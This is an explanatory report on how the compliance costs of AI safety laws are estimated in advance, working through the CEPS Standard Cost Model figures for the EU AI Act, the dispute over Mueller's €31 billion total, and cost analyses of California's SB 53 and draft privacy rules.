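# Estimating the Compliance Costs of AI Safety Regulation Before It Is Enacted

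## What compliance costs are and who estimates them

The compliance cost of a regulation is everything a firm spends or loses by obeying it, excluding what the firm would have spent anyway. Governments, companies and campaign groups estimate this cost while a law is still a draft, and legislators weigh the estimates against the harm the law might prevent. Many such estimates for AI regulation have appeared since April 2021, when the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the AI Act, which covers AI systems in every sector.

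Estimates of the cost of the proposed EU AI Act differed widely. Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, put it at €31 billion over five years. Mueller took his inputs from a study the Commission had ordered from another think tank, CEPS in Brussels, and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. CEPS researchers objected two months later in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). With the two corrections they made there, their study supports less than a tenth of his total. The dispute was over which spending to count, so the terms need defining before the arithmetic.

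### Kinds of cost

Most of the distinctions below follow the European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025), a manual that helps Commission officials sort costs. Administrative burden is the part of compliance cost spent on recording, reporting and supplying information. A firm that sells software for screening job applicants bears it when an engineer documents the system's design and training data. Substantive cost is the part spent on changing the product or process itself, as when the same firm gathers more representative data so that the software treats older applicants fairly.

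Official usage varies. In the toolbox, "direct compliance costs" include both the substantive and administrative parts, and the substantive part is called "adjustment costs". The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the AI Act uses "compliance costs" for the substantive part alone and lists administrative burdens separately. Anyone comparing two official totals has to check which meaning applies to each.

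A firm pays one-off costs once, usually near the start, and recurring costs for as long as the rule stays in force. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems (those subject to the Act's full set of duties because of their use, for example in hiring or credit) to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. CEPS put the cost of building one from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, and the cost of maintaining it at €71,400 a year. Five years of maintenance come to €357,000 before discounting, more than the upper estimate for set-up, and an estimate that covers only the first year leaves out most of it.

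Direct costs follow from the legal provisions themselves, while indirect costs arise in neighbouring markets. If the law requires a developer to test a credit-scoring system, the testing is a direct cost. If the developer then raises its price, the bank that buys the system bears an indirect cost. The Regulatory Policy Committee reviews British government assessments. Its guidance, *Direct versus indirect impacts* (2019), treats an impact as likely to be direct if the measure changes the cost of a business activity and the impact falls on the businesses that must comply. The British threshold for exempting small measures counts only net direct cost to business, so a measure whose costs are mostly indirect can fall below it.

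A company's loss need not be a loss to society. If a company withdraws its exam-marking software from the EU and a competitor picks up its customers, the competitor gains most of the revenue the company loses. Society loses only what nobody recovers, such as the quality of marking in schools that switched to a worse product. The Commission estimated in 2021 that a supplier of remote biometric identification (software that recognises faces in a crowd, for instance) would pay a notified body €3,000 to €7,500 per product to review its documentation. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has authorised to check products against legal requirements before sale. The fee is a real cost to society as well as to the firm because it buys hours of skilled work. A levy that only moves money from the firm to the treasury is a cost to the firm but has roughly no net cost to society.

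A firm loses revenue while it waits for approval, for example when it cannot release a finished model until an assessor has time to review it. The Commission classes unnecessary waiting as a "hassle cost" and concedes that its officials mostly leave hassle costs out because the category has no clear definition. The CEPS team also left them out of its *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, on the grounds that they are hard to put into money.

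The costs of products that never launch are even harder to estimate. A start-up that drops a medical triage tool rather than pay for its assessment leaves no invoice, and no survey of AI products will find the tool. Mueller's €31 billion leaves out these costs as well. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (2021), the parent of his think tank, explained in its summary of the report that deterred investment and departing founders would add to the total. The highest and lowest figures in the dispute therefore both omit these costs, which could be large.

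Compliance costs include only those the firm would not have borne anyway. Estimators therefore subtract the business-as-usual share, the fraction of the required work that firms would do without the rule. A developer that already tests its product for accuracy, because customers would reject an inaccurate one, incurs no extra cost from a legal duty to test accuracy. The size of the subtraction depends on what the estimator assumes would happen without the rule. The European Commission measured the AI Act's costs against a world without national AI laws, although it expected member states to pass their own if the EU did nothing. Measured against conflicting national laws, the extra cost of one EU law would have been smaller, and possibly negative.

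### What AI safety laws require

The duties that generate these costs recur from one law to the next:

- Documentation. Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system keeps technical documentation and updates it after any substantial change.
- Testing. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm.
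- Published safety frameworks. California's SB 53, its narrower successor from 2025, applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must review that document at least once a year.
- Incident reports. Under SB 53 a frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours.
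- Outside audits. SB 1047 would have required an independent auditor, and so did an early draft of SB 53.
- Approval before release. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required suppliers of remote biometric identification to pass a notified body's assessment before sale, unless they had followed harmonised technical standards.

Documentation, frameworks and incident reports are mostly administrative burden, and testing is a substantive cost. An audit combines a fee with the staff time needed to answer the auditor, and approval adds delay to both. The cost of a legal duty also depends on what a developer already does. Under SB 53, for example, a developer can meet the duty to publish a transparency report through a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and limits. Large laboratories already release system cards with new models, so the duty adds almost no cost for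 them, while a newcomer that does not publish system cards would bear the full cost.

### Who must produce an estimate, and when

Executive bodies have most of the obligation to estimate compliance costs, and they must do so at fixed points in the process. The European Commission prepares an impact assessment, an official study of expected costs and benefits, before it adopts a proposal likely to have significant effects. For the AI Act, CEPS and its partners estimated the costs in late 2020. Commission staff then used that estimate to compare several options, from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for all AI, and published the comparison with the proposal on 21 April 2021. The staff conceded that they could not estimate the costs precisely, because legislators had not yet settled which uses would count as high-risk.

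In the United States, Executive Order 12866 of 1993 requires federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of any rule that may have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, both when they propose the rule and when they finalise it. The agency then sends its analysis for review to a regulatory office inside the White House budget office, as Carey (2016) describes in *Methods of Estimating the Total Cost of Federal Regulations*, a report for Congress's research service. Two statutes require further analyses, one for rules that burden small businesses and one for mandates on states and private firms, but in practice they apply to few rules. The 1993 order left out independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. A February 2025 order brought most of them under the same review.

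Carey mainly discusses how little even a full set of such estimates settles. The budget office added up the agencies' own figures in its 2014 report and put the total cost of federal regulation at between $68.5 billion and $101.8 billion. A widely quoted study from the same year put it at $2.028 trillion, mostly by relating the size of economies to an index of how much regulation each country has. The first method misses indirect costs and every rule whose costs nobody estimated. The second relies on an index that Carey thinks cannot support the estimate.

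The Paperwork Reduction Act sets a separate procedure for reporting duties. Before federal agencies collect anything, they must estimate the hours that a form, survey or reporting requirement will take, publish the estimate for comment and obtain the White House office's approval. The Act applies to requests that reach ten or more people or firms, and its regulations treat any reporting duty in a general rule as meeting that test. A federal incident-reporting rule for AI developers would therefore need an hours estimate even if fewer than ten companies were large enough to fall under it. The estimate would cover only administrative burden.

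California asks its agencies for a standardized regulatory impact assessment when a regulation's economic impact will exceed $50 million in a twelve-month period. The agency sends the assessment to the state's Department of Finance, which comments before public consultation on the proposal. The state's privacy regulator wrote such an assessment for its rules on automated decision-making.

Congress gets its figures from the Congressional Budget Office, its nonpartisan budget analyst. When a committee reports a bill to the full chamber, the office must identify any mandates the bill places on private firms. It must also judge whether the mandates' direct cost would exceed $100 million a year in 1996 dollars, or about double that today. Often the office reports only whether the cost is above or below this threshold.

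### Bills that nobody costs

None of these procedures applies to bills in state legislatures, which have written most of America's law on frontier AI. State legislatures rely on fiscal notes, short statements of what a bill would cost the government. These notes can contain little about the companies a bill regulates, as the one for SB 53 shows. Annika Carlson prepared the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' analysis, *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 20 August 2025. The draft she analyzed required large developers to publish safety protocols and transparency reports, to report incidents, and from 2030 to hire an outside auditor every year.

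Carlson's section on fiscal effects covers five public bodies. The state's justice department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. The Government Operations Agency wanted $2.5 million to plan a public computing cluster. The University of California, the Labor Commissioner and the courts faced costs that Carlson could not quantify, though she noted that a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour to run. She gave no figure, even a rough one, for developers' costs. This is not a lapse, since an appropriations committee is concerned with the state budget, but it means that a legislator could read the whole financial analysis of an AI safety bill without seeing any estimate of its main cost.

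The bill changed on 5 September, sixteen days after that hearing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which John Bennett prepared for a further hearing on 11 September, lists the amendments. They dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also moved incident reports from the justice department to the Office of Emergency Services, so part of the state's own cost estimate now described work that a different office would do.

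Bennett's analysis also has no estimate of developers' costs, only letters about the bill. Anthropic, a frontier developer that supported the bill, wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many competitors already did, which implies a high business-as-usual share. Three trade associations objected to the frequency of reports on internal risk assessments and to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. Neither side estimated the costs, so anyone who wants an estimate for SB 53 has to build it from sources outside the legislature.

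### Estimates of drafts

A compliance cost estimate covers only the draft of the law it was based on. The Commission estimated the AI Act's compliance costs in 2021, but the Parliament and the member states rewrote much of the Act before it entered into force in August 2024. The largest addition was a set of duties for general-purpose models, the heaviest of which apply only to models above a computing threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission's estimate doesn't include the cost of these duties because they weren't in the 2021 proposal.

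Amendments to a law that has already passed can escape impact assessment altogether. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in an "omnibus", a package that amends several laws at once, and argued that such technical changes needed no impact assessment. One change would postpone the rules on high-risk systems, to August 2028 at the latest. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticizes the staff document that the Commission published instead, which gave an estimate of the savings to business but not of any costs. The EU's Ombudsman had already made a preliminary finding of maladministration in how the Commission prepared an earlier omnibus on sustainability rules. By November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €22b red tape cuts as single market focus deepens* (2026), the Commission had proposed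 twelve such packages and was claiming that these and its other simplification measures could save more than €22 billion a year.

A count of savings alone leaves out any extra work a change creates. For example, companies that judge their own systems exempt from the high-risk rules would no longer have to enter them in an EU database. The Commission valued this saving at €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total, which implies 1,485 companies. It did not estimate the extra work for the authorities, who would have to find by other means any company that had wrongly judged its system exempt.

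## The Standard Cost Model applied to the EU AI Act

The €100 that each company would save by skipping an entry in the EU database comes from a short calculation in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Officials allowed a firm 2.5 hours to understand the requirement, register and enter its system, and priced the hour at €40. Multiplying the result by the number of companies gave the yearly total. This is a small example of the Standard Cost Model, a method that almost every EU country uses:

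cost = time × hourly wage × frequency × number of firms, plus purchases

Time is how long a normally efficient firm needs to do a task once, and frequency is how many times a year the firm must do it. Purchases cover software, outside experts and anything else the firm's own staff cannot supply.

The Standard Cost Model comes from the Netherlands, where officials wanted to measure administrative burden. Other governments, and later the Commission, extended it to cover substantive costs as well. Germany added standard tables of how many minutes activities take. An official looks up an activity, such as checking data or holding an internal meeting, decides whether it is easy, moderate or complex, and finds the corresponding time.

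CEPS, ICF and Wavestone used the German version of the Standard Cost Model to estimate the cost of complying with the AI Act in their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. There was no draft law yet, so they used the five sets of requirements for high-risk AI that the Commission had proposed in a White Paper, published for consultation in February 2020. These covered training data, records, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. The team estimated the cost of meeting each set for a hypothetical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop.

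### One duty, from legal text to euros

The record-keeping duty shows the method step by step. From the White Paper, the team drew six obligations. A developer would have to:

- describe the data it used to train and test the system
- keep the datasets themselves
- document how it programmed and trained the system
- document how the finished system works, including its limits and margin of error
- give the authorities all of this on request
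- protect trade secrets in the process

The team then split each obligation into tasks from a list of 16 administrative activities, such as learning what the rule requires, filling in forms, correcting errors and attending a training course. It assigned no minutes to describing the training data, because it had already counted that work under the training-data duty. It assigned the other five obligations 23, 215, 875, 338 and 780 minutes. Documenting how the finished system works took the longest, about two working days. To account for frequency, the team counted half the time that an audit by public authorities takes, because it expected one every two years.

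These minutes add up to 2,231, or just over 37 hours, which cost €1,190 at the team's rate of €32 an hour. Companies had told the team that they would need a trained data officer but could spread the cost over several products, so the team added €3,200 a year for a twentieth of a full-time post. That brought the cost of the duty to €4,390.

The timed tasks make up only 27% of this sum. The rest depends on a single round-number assumption, a twentieth of a job. If the team had assumed a tenth, the estimated cost of the duty would have been €7,590, and timing the tasks more carefully would have changed that figure little.

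### All five duties

The team priced the other four duties in the same way.

| Duty | Minutes | Staff time at €32 an hour | Extra staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5,180.5 | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Records | 2,231 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information | 6,800 | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 1,620 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 4,750 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
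| All five | 20,581.5 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The training-data duty has nine parts, of which testing takes the longest, at 1,685 minutes. The nine parts add up to 4,700.5 minutes, but the team mistakenly used a total 480 minutes higher, which overstates the cost by €256.

The estimate for the information duty is more doubtful. Its largest item is the time spent answering customers' queries, which the team included because companies with experience of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had stressed it. The team labelled this column "per month" but counted its 1,800 minutes only once in the yearly total. If a firm spends 30 hours a month on queries, the duty costs about €14,200 a year rather than €3,627.

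Human oversight means that a person can monitor the system and step in or switch it off. For this, the team assumed a tenth of a data scientist's post (€6,400), €500 of software and 27 hours of preparation and training. For robustness and accuracy, it counted 79 hours of staff time, a twentieth of a data scientist's post and €5,000 for outside specialists who try to break into the system. The €5,000 was the low end of the team's estimate for such a test, which ran up to €10,000.

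The total of €29,277 is 17.2% of the notional system's €170,000 cost. Of this total, €10,977 is for 343 hours of timed work, and the remaining €18,300 is for a fifth of a post, the security test and the software.

### The price of an hour

The rate of €32 was the EU average for the information and communication sector, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. At a workshop in October 2020, most of the experts told the team that this was too low to reflect what AI specialists earn. The team kept the rate because the objectors worked in the more advanced economies, while the estimate was for the EU as a whole.

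At €100 an hour, the 343 hours cost €34,300 and the total rises to about €52,600, or 31% of the system's price. The team also priced the fifth of a post at €32 an hour, and repricing it at €100 too brings the total to about €79,800, or 47%. The €100 rate is only an illustration, but €32 now looks low even as an average. In 2025 the European Commission priced the database entry at €40 an hour, rounding up Eurostat's 2020 figure of €37.19 for the same sector.

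### Outside checks and quality management

Some firms must also prove compliance through a conformity assessment, the check a product must pass before it can be sold in the EU. The CEPS team estimated the cost of two forms of this assessment, both modelled on the EU's rules for medical devices.

In a type examination, a notified body inspects a single product. The firm first writes a technical file. The team had no timings for AI, so it used the 150 hours that an earlier study had found for laptops, which comes to €4,800. The notified body spends 16 hours reading the file and 19 testing the system, at €400 an hour, and then 14 hours auditing data and records at €300 an hour. Its charge of €18,200 brings the firm's total to €23,000. For products that already go through a similar check, such as toys, the team halved the cost of writing the file and testing the system, which lowered the total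 to €16,800.

The team judged these figures consistent with the cost of similar checks, although most of those checks cost more. A French security certificate for IT products costs €25,000 to €35,000, a Dutch one averages €40,000, and the check for a laptop costs €24,800. Experts from the medical device industry told the team that notified bodies rarely if ever carry out type examinations of software, because they lack the expertise, cannot test software exhaustively and fear the legal consequences of missing a defect. This cheaper form of assessment may therefore be unavailable to many AI developers.

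The alternative is an audit of the firm's whole quality management system, followed by a review of the documents for each product. The team's figures for this come from two interviews with one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips. He described a firm of 100 employees that brings one medical device to market. Of eleven people who answered a survey at the workshop, six thought his estimates the most realistic. For a firm that starts from nothing, they break down as follows:

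- €80,100 to €160,100 to build the quality management system
- €32,550 to €65,100 for a notified body to audit it
- €62,550 to set up and audit a separate system for information security
- €4,800 for staff training and for documenting the system
- €13,000 to €37,500 for the first product's documents and their review

The sum is €193,000 to €330,050. A firm that only has to upgrade an existing system pays €117,750 to €174,800. (The study's own table has the headings for these two cases the wrong way round, while the text beside it has them right.)

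The yearly cost of €71,400 consists of €9,000 for an audit and €62,400 for one full-time employee. The team gave the same amount for firms that already had a quality management system, although it wrote that maintaining one is indistinguishable from normal practice for them. By that reasoning, the law costs such a firm only the €9,000 audit each year.

In the first year, a firm without a quality management system would spend €264,400 to €401,450, well over the price of the notional AI system. Adding the €29,277 would probably count some work twice, since an expert told the team that a medical device firm's bill for product documents includes its own testing. A firm with twenty AI systems would pay for the set-up only once. The team did not know how many firms would choose this form of assessment. It assumed that every system would go through a type examination, so its total for the economy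 leaves out the cost of building quality management systems.

### How the Commission reached around €10,000

Two very different cost figures for the same duties are still in use. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), an October 2026 article on a Korean news site, put the cost at about €29,300 per system a year. The Commission's 2025 staff paper gives a theoretical maximum of around €10,000 for companies that follow standard business procedures. Both figures start from the CEPS team's table, but they differ because Commission staff removed or reduced the cost of one duty after another in the 2021 impact assessment.

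They set aside the €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, arguing that a firm has to make sure its product works whether or not a law requires it. Only firms that fell short of normal practice would face this cost. The argument is convincing for accuracy, but measuring and explaining accuracy takes 1,205 of the duty's 4,750 minutes, and those 1,205 minutes cost €643. Much of the €10,733 pays for outside security testers, checks against deliberate attacks and part of a data scientist's post. A maker of recruitment software might well not buy all of that without a legal requirement.

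The staff also moved the cost of human oversight, €7,764 in the CEPS table, from the supplier to the user. For example, a bank that buys a credit-scoring system pays the person who reviews the system's decisions. The staff estimated that oversight would cost a user that needs it €5,000 to €8,000 a year, or €25,000 to €40,000 over five years, but left this out of their total for the economy.

The three remaining duties cost €10,780, which is the "around €10,000" figure. To work out the total cost in 2021, the staff first subtracted about a third of this as the business-as-usual share, leaving €6,000 to €7,000 per system by 2025.

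The CEPS team had arrived at a similar discount for 2025, 36%. It ranked 17 sectors by how intensively they use data and assumed that IT, the top sector, would have done half of the required work anyway, a share nobody had measured. It gave the other sectors proportionally smaller shares and assumed they would catch up over five years. The 36% was an average over all five duties. The Commission first removed robustness entirely, because firms would do that work anyway, and then applied a discount of about the same size to the other duties, so it probably subtracted some of the same spending twice.

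The Commission also cut the estimated cost of outside checks. For the few systems that would need one, it counted €3,000 to €7,500, which is Cobbaert's figure for reviewing one product's documents. It left out the type examination, at €16,800 to €23,000. It also left out the cost of building a quality management system, because its staff presumed that any firm facing an outside check already had one. The staff mentioned the audits but gave only a daily rate of €1,000 to €2,000. The presumption is fair for a maker of lifts or medical devices. A start-up that sells hiring software needs no outside check, but it still has to run a quality management system, and the Commission's figures include nothing for setting one up.

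The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews impact assessments within the Commission, received a draft of the AI Act's assessment in February 2021. The Board noted the estimated costs and let the proposal proceed, subject to its recommendations.

The European Commission's November 2025 staff paper repeats the €10,000 figure but says that no reliable calculations of compliance costs exist yet because most of the Act does not apply. It adds that costs would rise significantly without harmonised standards, the agreed technical specifications that show firms how to comply. The European standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline for these. The 2021 estimate also did not cover a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which legislators added during negotiations. The paper estimates that this duty costs each company up to €1,000 a year, on top of training that firms provide anyway.

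Neither figure can be compared with realised costs for some time. The European Parliament adopted the postponement of the high-risk rules in June 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards this change as little more than buying time. The rules now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

### What the method does well

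Anyone who doubts a number in a Standard Cost Model estimate can replace it. The effect of a higher wage on the AI Act figures, for example, takes a minute to work out. The Commission's reductions can be challenged in the same way, because each one removes a named duty with a known cost. A critic who accepts the Commission's reasoning on oversight but thinks suppliers would not otherwise do the robustness work gets a third figure, €21,500 before any discount.

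The method also requires estimators to read a law clause by clause. They find work they would otherwise miss, such as answering customers, and overlaps between duties. For example, the team assigned no time to a record that another duty already required.

The Standard Cost Model works best for duties that are short and much the same for every firm. Two officials might disagree over whether a database entry takes two hours or four, but at €40 an hour their estimates would differ by only €80. The Dutch designed the model for forms and registrations, and much of the AI Act requires other kinds of work.

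### Where it breaks down

An average of €10,000 might describe hardly any real company if established suppliers pay almost nothing and newcomers pay the full €29,277. The Commission acknowledged that AI systems range from very cheap to very expensive. The CEPS team also did not distinguish between the company that develops a system and the one that uses it. A hospital, for example, may buy a diagnostic tool and retrain it on its own patients' records. The team thought a notified body would then probably have to audit both the developer's and the hospital's data, but its estimate includes only one audit.

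The €170,000 system is hypothetical, and its price is thinly sourced. The price came from the websites of three companies that sell software or marketing services, where a custom system cost between about €5,000 and €250,000. The choice of price affects the result, although the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* argues that it hardly matters because experts judged the compliance cost as a percentage of the price. The minutes used to calculate that cost came from German tables of how long office tasks take, and filling in a form takes as long for a cheap system as for an expensive one. If the study had chosen €85,000 and kept the same minutes and purchases, the compliance cost would have been 34% of the price rather than 17.2%.

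The choice matters because the team assumed that compliance cost is proportional to price when it scaled its result up to the whole economy. Under this assumption, a €340,000 system counts as two units and has an estimated compliance cost of about €58,600, while the estimate for a €5,000 system is €861. That €861 has to cover all five duties, but it would pay for only about a sixth of the €5,000 security test. The team was more careful with quality management systems, where it treated half of the set-up cost as fixed regardless of firm size.

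Some duties cannot be timed. The team admitted that human oversight did not fit the standard tables, because nobody knew what kind of oversight the law would accept or whether systems would need redesigning to allow it. The tenth of a post was therefore a guess. Other substantive costs got no figure. The table for the information duty lists changes to make a system explainable but gives no cost for them. The robustness table lists a possible redesign to make results reproducible, followed by a question mark.

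Training data is the clearest example of a cost the estimate understates. The team allots 180 minutes, or €96 of staff time, to using a sufficiently broad dataset, which is central to preventing discrimination. That might cover the paperwork, but a company whose recruitment software has seen few older applicants would have to find and label thousands of new examples. The team's summary also lists €500 for extra data, but the totals can include only one €500 purchase, and the human oversight table already counts that amount as software.

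The estimate also leaves out legal advice, because the team could not tell how many hours a firm would need. The companies it surveyed called legal advice an important part of their costs, and lawyers' fees ranged from €250 to €1,600 an hour. Twenty hours would add €5,000 at the lower rate and €32,000 at the higher rate, and the higher total is more than the cost of all five duties together.

The frequency term is a problem even where the time estimates are sound. The team calls the €29,277 an annual cost but, in scaling up, charges it once for each new system. The Commission likewise treats its own figure as a fixed cost of each new application. Some of the work, such as documenting how the system was trained, happens once, but the fifth of a post costs €12,800 every year the system is in use. Over five years, compliance for one system would cost €29,277 if nothing recurs, about €80,500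 if only the post does, and €146,400 if everything does.

The formula also has no term for waiting time, although the French security certificate the team used as a comparison takes around three months to obtain.

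## From one AI system to the whole economy

To get from €29,277 for one notional AI system to a cost for the whole EU, the CEPS team needed three more numbers:

total cost = (AI spending ÷ €170,000) × €29,277 × coverage × (1 − business-as-usual share)

The number of "AI units" is a year's AI spending divided by €170,000, the price of the notional system. Coverage is the share of those units that the law treats as high-risk, and the last term, business as usual, subtracts the work that firms would do anyway. Mueller and CEPS used the same unit cost and market forecast, but their totals differ by a factor of thirteen because they made different assumptions about coverage and business as usual.

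### Market size

The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* based its spending figures on two commercial forecasts of the global AI market, a 2020 forecast by Grand View Research for the high case and a 2018 forecast by Allied Market Research for the low one. The team assumed that the EU would account for 22% of the world total, which was Europe's share of the market for AI software. That put EU spending in 2025 at €66.3 billion on the high forecast, which the team thought more likely, and €31.7 billion on the low one.

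At €170,000 each, €66.3 billion buys about 390,000 units. If the law covered all of them and firms would otherwise have done none of the required work, compliance would cost €11.4 billion in 2025. On the low forecast it would cost €5.5 billion, so the choice of market report alone can roughly double the estimate.

Spending is also a doubtful measure of the number of systems. The team assumed that developers only break even, so customers' total spending on a system equals what it cost to build. Suppose a company builds a hiring tool for €170,000 and sells €17 million worth of licences. The formula gives 100 units and a compliance cost of €2.9 million, although the company has only one product to document and test. The total is too high wherever a few products take most of the sales.

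### The €31 billion dispute

The totals below come from adding up the team's yearly figures.

| What the estimate includes | 2025, high forecast | 2021–25, high forecast | 2021–25, low forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI, nothing subtracted | €11.4bn | €31.3bn | €13.6bn |
| All AI, less business as usual | €7.3bn | €24.2bn | €10.4bn |
| 10% of AI, nothing subtracted | €1.1bn | €3.1bn | €1.4bn |
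| 10% of AI, less business as usual | €0.7bn | €2.4bn | €1.0bn |

*AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the press release for Mueller's report, gives almost the same figure as the top row. CEPS researchers suspected that Mueller had multiplied their 17% (€29,277 as a share of €170,000) by the high forecast of AI spending. The arithmetic supports this, since the forecast totals €182 billion over the five years, and 17% of that is €30.9 billion.

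The researchers objected that most AI is not high-risk, and that the 17% applies in full only to a company that does none of the required work already. They had assumed that only 10% of AI would be high-risk. In the table, cutting coverage to that 10% alone removes €28 billion of the €31.3 billion, while subtracting the work companies already do alone removes €7 billion.

The 10% is an assumption. The study acknowledges that nobody knew the true share, which would depend on how legislators defined high-risk AI. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%, which gives a five-year cost of €1.2 billion to €3.6 billion.

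In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*, Mueller agreed that "the debate rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk." His report classed about 35% of the economy as high-risk by counting whole sectors, including education, finance and health. CEPS correctly replied that the Act lists uses rather than sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not a university's timetabling software. Even with Mueller's share, €31 billion is too high, since 35% of €31.3 billion is about €11 billion.

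Mueller's other headline claim, that compliance costs would reduce AI investment by almost 20%, also implies that his total is too high. With a fifth less AI to bring into compliance, the cost would fall to about €25 billion.

Mueller's better argument is about quality management systems. He said his figure included them, and Commission staff replied that including them would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already had one. The €31 billion doesn't appear to include them, since 17% of AI spending comes to nearly that amount. They do make up most of his other well-known figure, the €400,000 that a small business might pay for one high-risk product.

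A rough estimate of what the omission is worth is possible with a later count of companies. In 2025 the European Commission estimated that up to 7,425 EU companies develop high-risk AI. It started from the 222,750 companies with at least ten employees that use AI, assumed that a third of them also develop it, and took 10% of those. (The 10% was originally a share of systems. A developer with several products is more likely to have at least one high-risk product, so the share of companies is probably higher.)

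If none of the 7,425 companies had a quality management system, building one for each would cost €1.4 billion to €2.5 billion at CEPS's prices, which could double the CEPS total. Five years of upkeep would add another €2.7 billion. Most of these companies presumably have a system already, so this is close to a worst case. Even so, the total stays below €8 billion, about a quarter of Mueller's headline figure.

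### How CEPS estimated business as usual

The CEPS team set IT's discount at 50% and scaled the other sectors' discounts by how intensively each sector uses data. It updated a 2016 index of data intensity to 2020 and divided each sector's score by IT's. Transport scored 11% of IT's level, so its discount was 5.6%.

Manufacturing got only 4%, which looks too low. Makers of lifts and medical devices belong to that sector, and they already test and document their products under other EU laws. An index of data use does not measure this.

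The discount averaged 9% across all 17 sectors. The 36% that the team used for 2025 also assumes that the lagging sectors would learn. The team raised their scores by 5% in 2021 and by 10% the year after, then by half in 2023 and by three-quarters in 2024, and doubled them in 2025, compounding the increases and capping each score at IT's. Together the increases multiply a score by about six, which is enough for finance, starting at 17% of IT's level, to match IT in 2025. The average discount rises from 13% in 2023 to 21% in 2024 and 36% in 2025.

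The study gives no data for this schedule. It puts the first big jump in 2023 because the team expected the Act to pass in 2022, and it attributes the rise to companies becoming familiar with their obligations. Familiarity may well make compliance cheaper, but the business-as-usual share is supposed to measure what companies would do without the law. A haulier that learns to keep training records because the Act requires them is bearing a cost of the Act.

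If preparedness had not improved, the discount for 2025 would be 9%. At 10% coverage, the cost that year would then be just over €1 billion rather than €726 million, about 43% more. The five-year difference is smaller, €2.8 billion against €2.4 billion, because most of the assumed learning comes at the end. Assuming that preparedness improves is a weakness in the CEPS estimate, but removing the assumption does little to close the gap with Mueller's.

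### California's count of companies

*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), prepared for the California Privacy Protection Agency, estimated the cost of the state's draft privacy rules using a count of companies in place of market spending. The rules, which the agency drafted in 2024, would make businesses assess the risks of certain uses of personal data and let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans.

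One of their smallest items shows the method. The draft required businesses with a mobile app to link to their privacy policy in the app. The economists started with the 52,326 businesses subject to the privacy law, kept the 43% that have an app, and removed the 35% of those that already had the link. For each remaining business they allowed half an hour of a software developer's time, or $45.57, for a total of $666,467.

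The risk assessments cost far more. After talking to people in the industry, the economists estimated that each business would spend 120 hours on them, at $56.40 an hour, the average wage of clerks, compliance officers and lawyers. That comes to $6,768 per business, or $354 million if all 52,326 businesses have to do them.

A full risk assessment takes several employees months, but the economists counted only 120 hours because they included just the "regulatory delta", meaning what the new rules would add to existing law. They reasoned that laws against unfair business practices already oblige companies to weigh the harm their data use does to consumers. Many companies may never have put this in writing. The new rules would make them start, and they would spend well over 120 hours, but the economists attribute the excess to the older laws. On the other hand, the economists made no deduction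 for companies that already prepare similar assessments under the GDPR or Colorado's privacy law. The business-as-usual share in the AI Act estimate differs from the regulatory delta because it is based on what companies already do, not on what the law already requires.

The economists did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses would have to assess their risks, so they estimated the cost if 25%, 50% or 100% of them did. The estimates were $89 million, $177 million and $354 million, and they used the average, $207 million, as their main estimate. That average is equivalent to assuming that 58% of the businesses would be covered, which was not one of their scenarios.

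Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, objects to this averaging. He argues that if a rule is meant to apply to every business, the main estimate should be the cost across all businesses. The economists wrote that only a small number of businesses would escape the risk-assessment duty, which points to a figure near $354 million. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) had published about that sum as an upper bound in a preliminary table in July 2024. An average could be defended if the economists had no idea how many businesses the rule would cover, since an economic model needs a single input.

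Rinehart's objection is weaker for the rules on automated decisions, because a business that never uses software to make such decisions has little to do to comply. For these rules, the economists assumed 240 to 360 hours of a developer's time per business, at $91.14 an hour, and the average over their three scenarios was $835 million. Their high scenario, $1.4 billion, assumes full coverage and 300 hours, the midpoint. At 360 hours it would be $1.7 billion, so the cost could exceed the published range.

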